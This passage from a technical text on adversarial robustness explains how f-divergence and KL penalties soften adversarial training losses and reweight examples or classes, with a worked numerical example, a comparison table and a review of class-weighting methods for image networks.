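The softened adversarial training of Wang and colleagues (Wang, Gao and Xie), described earlier, applies an f-divergence to the versions of each image and leaves the weights of the examples alone. At a price of $\eta$ per unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence, the loss on one example becomes

$$\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[e^{\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)/\eta}\big],$$

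where $\delta$ is uniform over the permitted changes.

Suppose the permitted region contains only four versions of an image, with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the formula gives a loss of 0.66, which is between the average, 0.5, and the maximum, 1.4, which ordinary adversarial training would use. The versions get relative weights from 0.57 to 2.10, the same as four separate examples with these losses would get in Kullback-Leibler DRO. With another choice of divergence, the loss becomes the CVaR over the versions.

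Softening the loss makes the inner problem easier, because the developer can estimate the softened loss from random samples instead of searching for the single worst version of each example. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the loss is convex in the parameters, their algorithm needs on the order of $1/\tau^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within $\tau$ of the best objective value. Every example keeps a weight of 1, so any gain in robustness from this method must come from how it treats perturbations.

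The two uses of the divergence can also be combined. If the opponent reweights examples with a Kullback-Leibler penalty at the same price $\eta$, the whole objective becomes

$$\eta\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[e^{\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta,y_i)/\eta}\big]\Big).$$

The opponent then treats all versions of all images as one large set, and a vulnerable image gains weight at the expense of others.

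### One weight for each class

Weighting examples by class can change which classifier is best, even when training minimizes the error itself, just as the group weights discussed earlier could. The objective is the group-level robust risk, where each class is a group and its loss is the class's error under attack.

The earlier one-feature example with an easy and a hard class shows the effect, again with an attack budget of 1.

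| Objective | Threshold | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.24 | 77.0% | 64.8% |
| With class weights, chi-square radius of at least 0.11 | −0.33 | 74.8% | 74.8% |

Weighting the easy class by two-thirds and the hard class by four-thirds raises worst-class robust accuracy by 10 points and lowers the average by about 2. On unaltered data, the errors become 4.8% and 12.2%, almost the same as the best ordinary classifier's. The weights therefore also undo the extra disparity that adversarial training caused here. Weights on individual examples would leave the threshold at 0.24 for any radius below saturation, because they preserve the ranking by average error under attack.

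Three methods for image networks apply this idea. Xu and colleagues proposed Fair-Robust-Learning in response to the class gaps they had found. It raises a class's weight when that class's error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, and it can also give a weak class a larger perturbation budget during training. The larger budget moves the boundary by altering inputs, so a gain from the full method does not show that reweighting helps unless the weights are also tested alone.

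Worst-class adversarial training is group DRO with the classes as groups and losses computed on perturbed inputs. It sets no limit on how far the class weights may move from equality. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* uses a divergence to limit the weights, so its objective lies between ordinary adversarial training and the worst-class objective.

A fair test of any of these methods would hold the attack, the budget and the checkpoint rule fixed and change only the class weights. It should report both average and worst-class robust accuracy, since a class weight can raise one by lowering the other. Even a clear gain would apply only to the named classes, not to groups within them. Waterbirds on land share a label with waterbirds on water, so class weights cannot increase one group's influence without increasing the other's.
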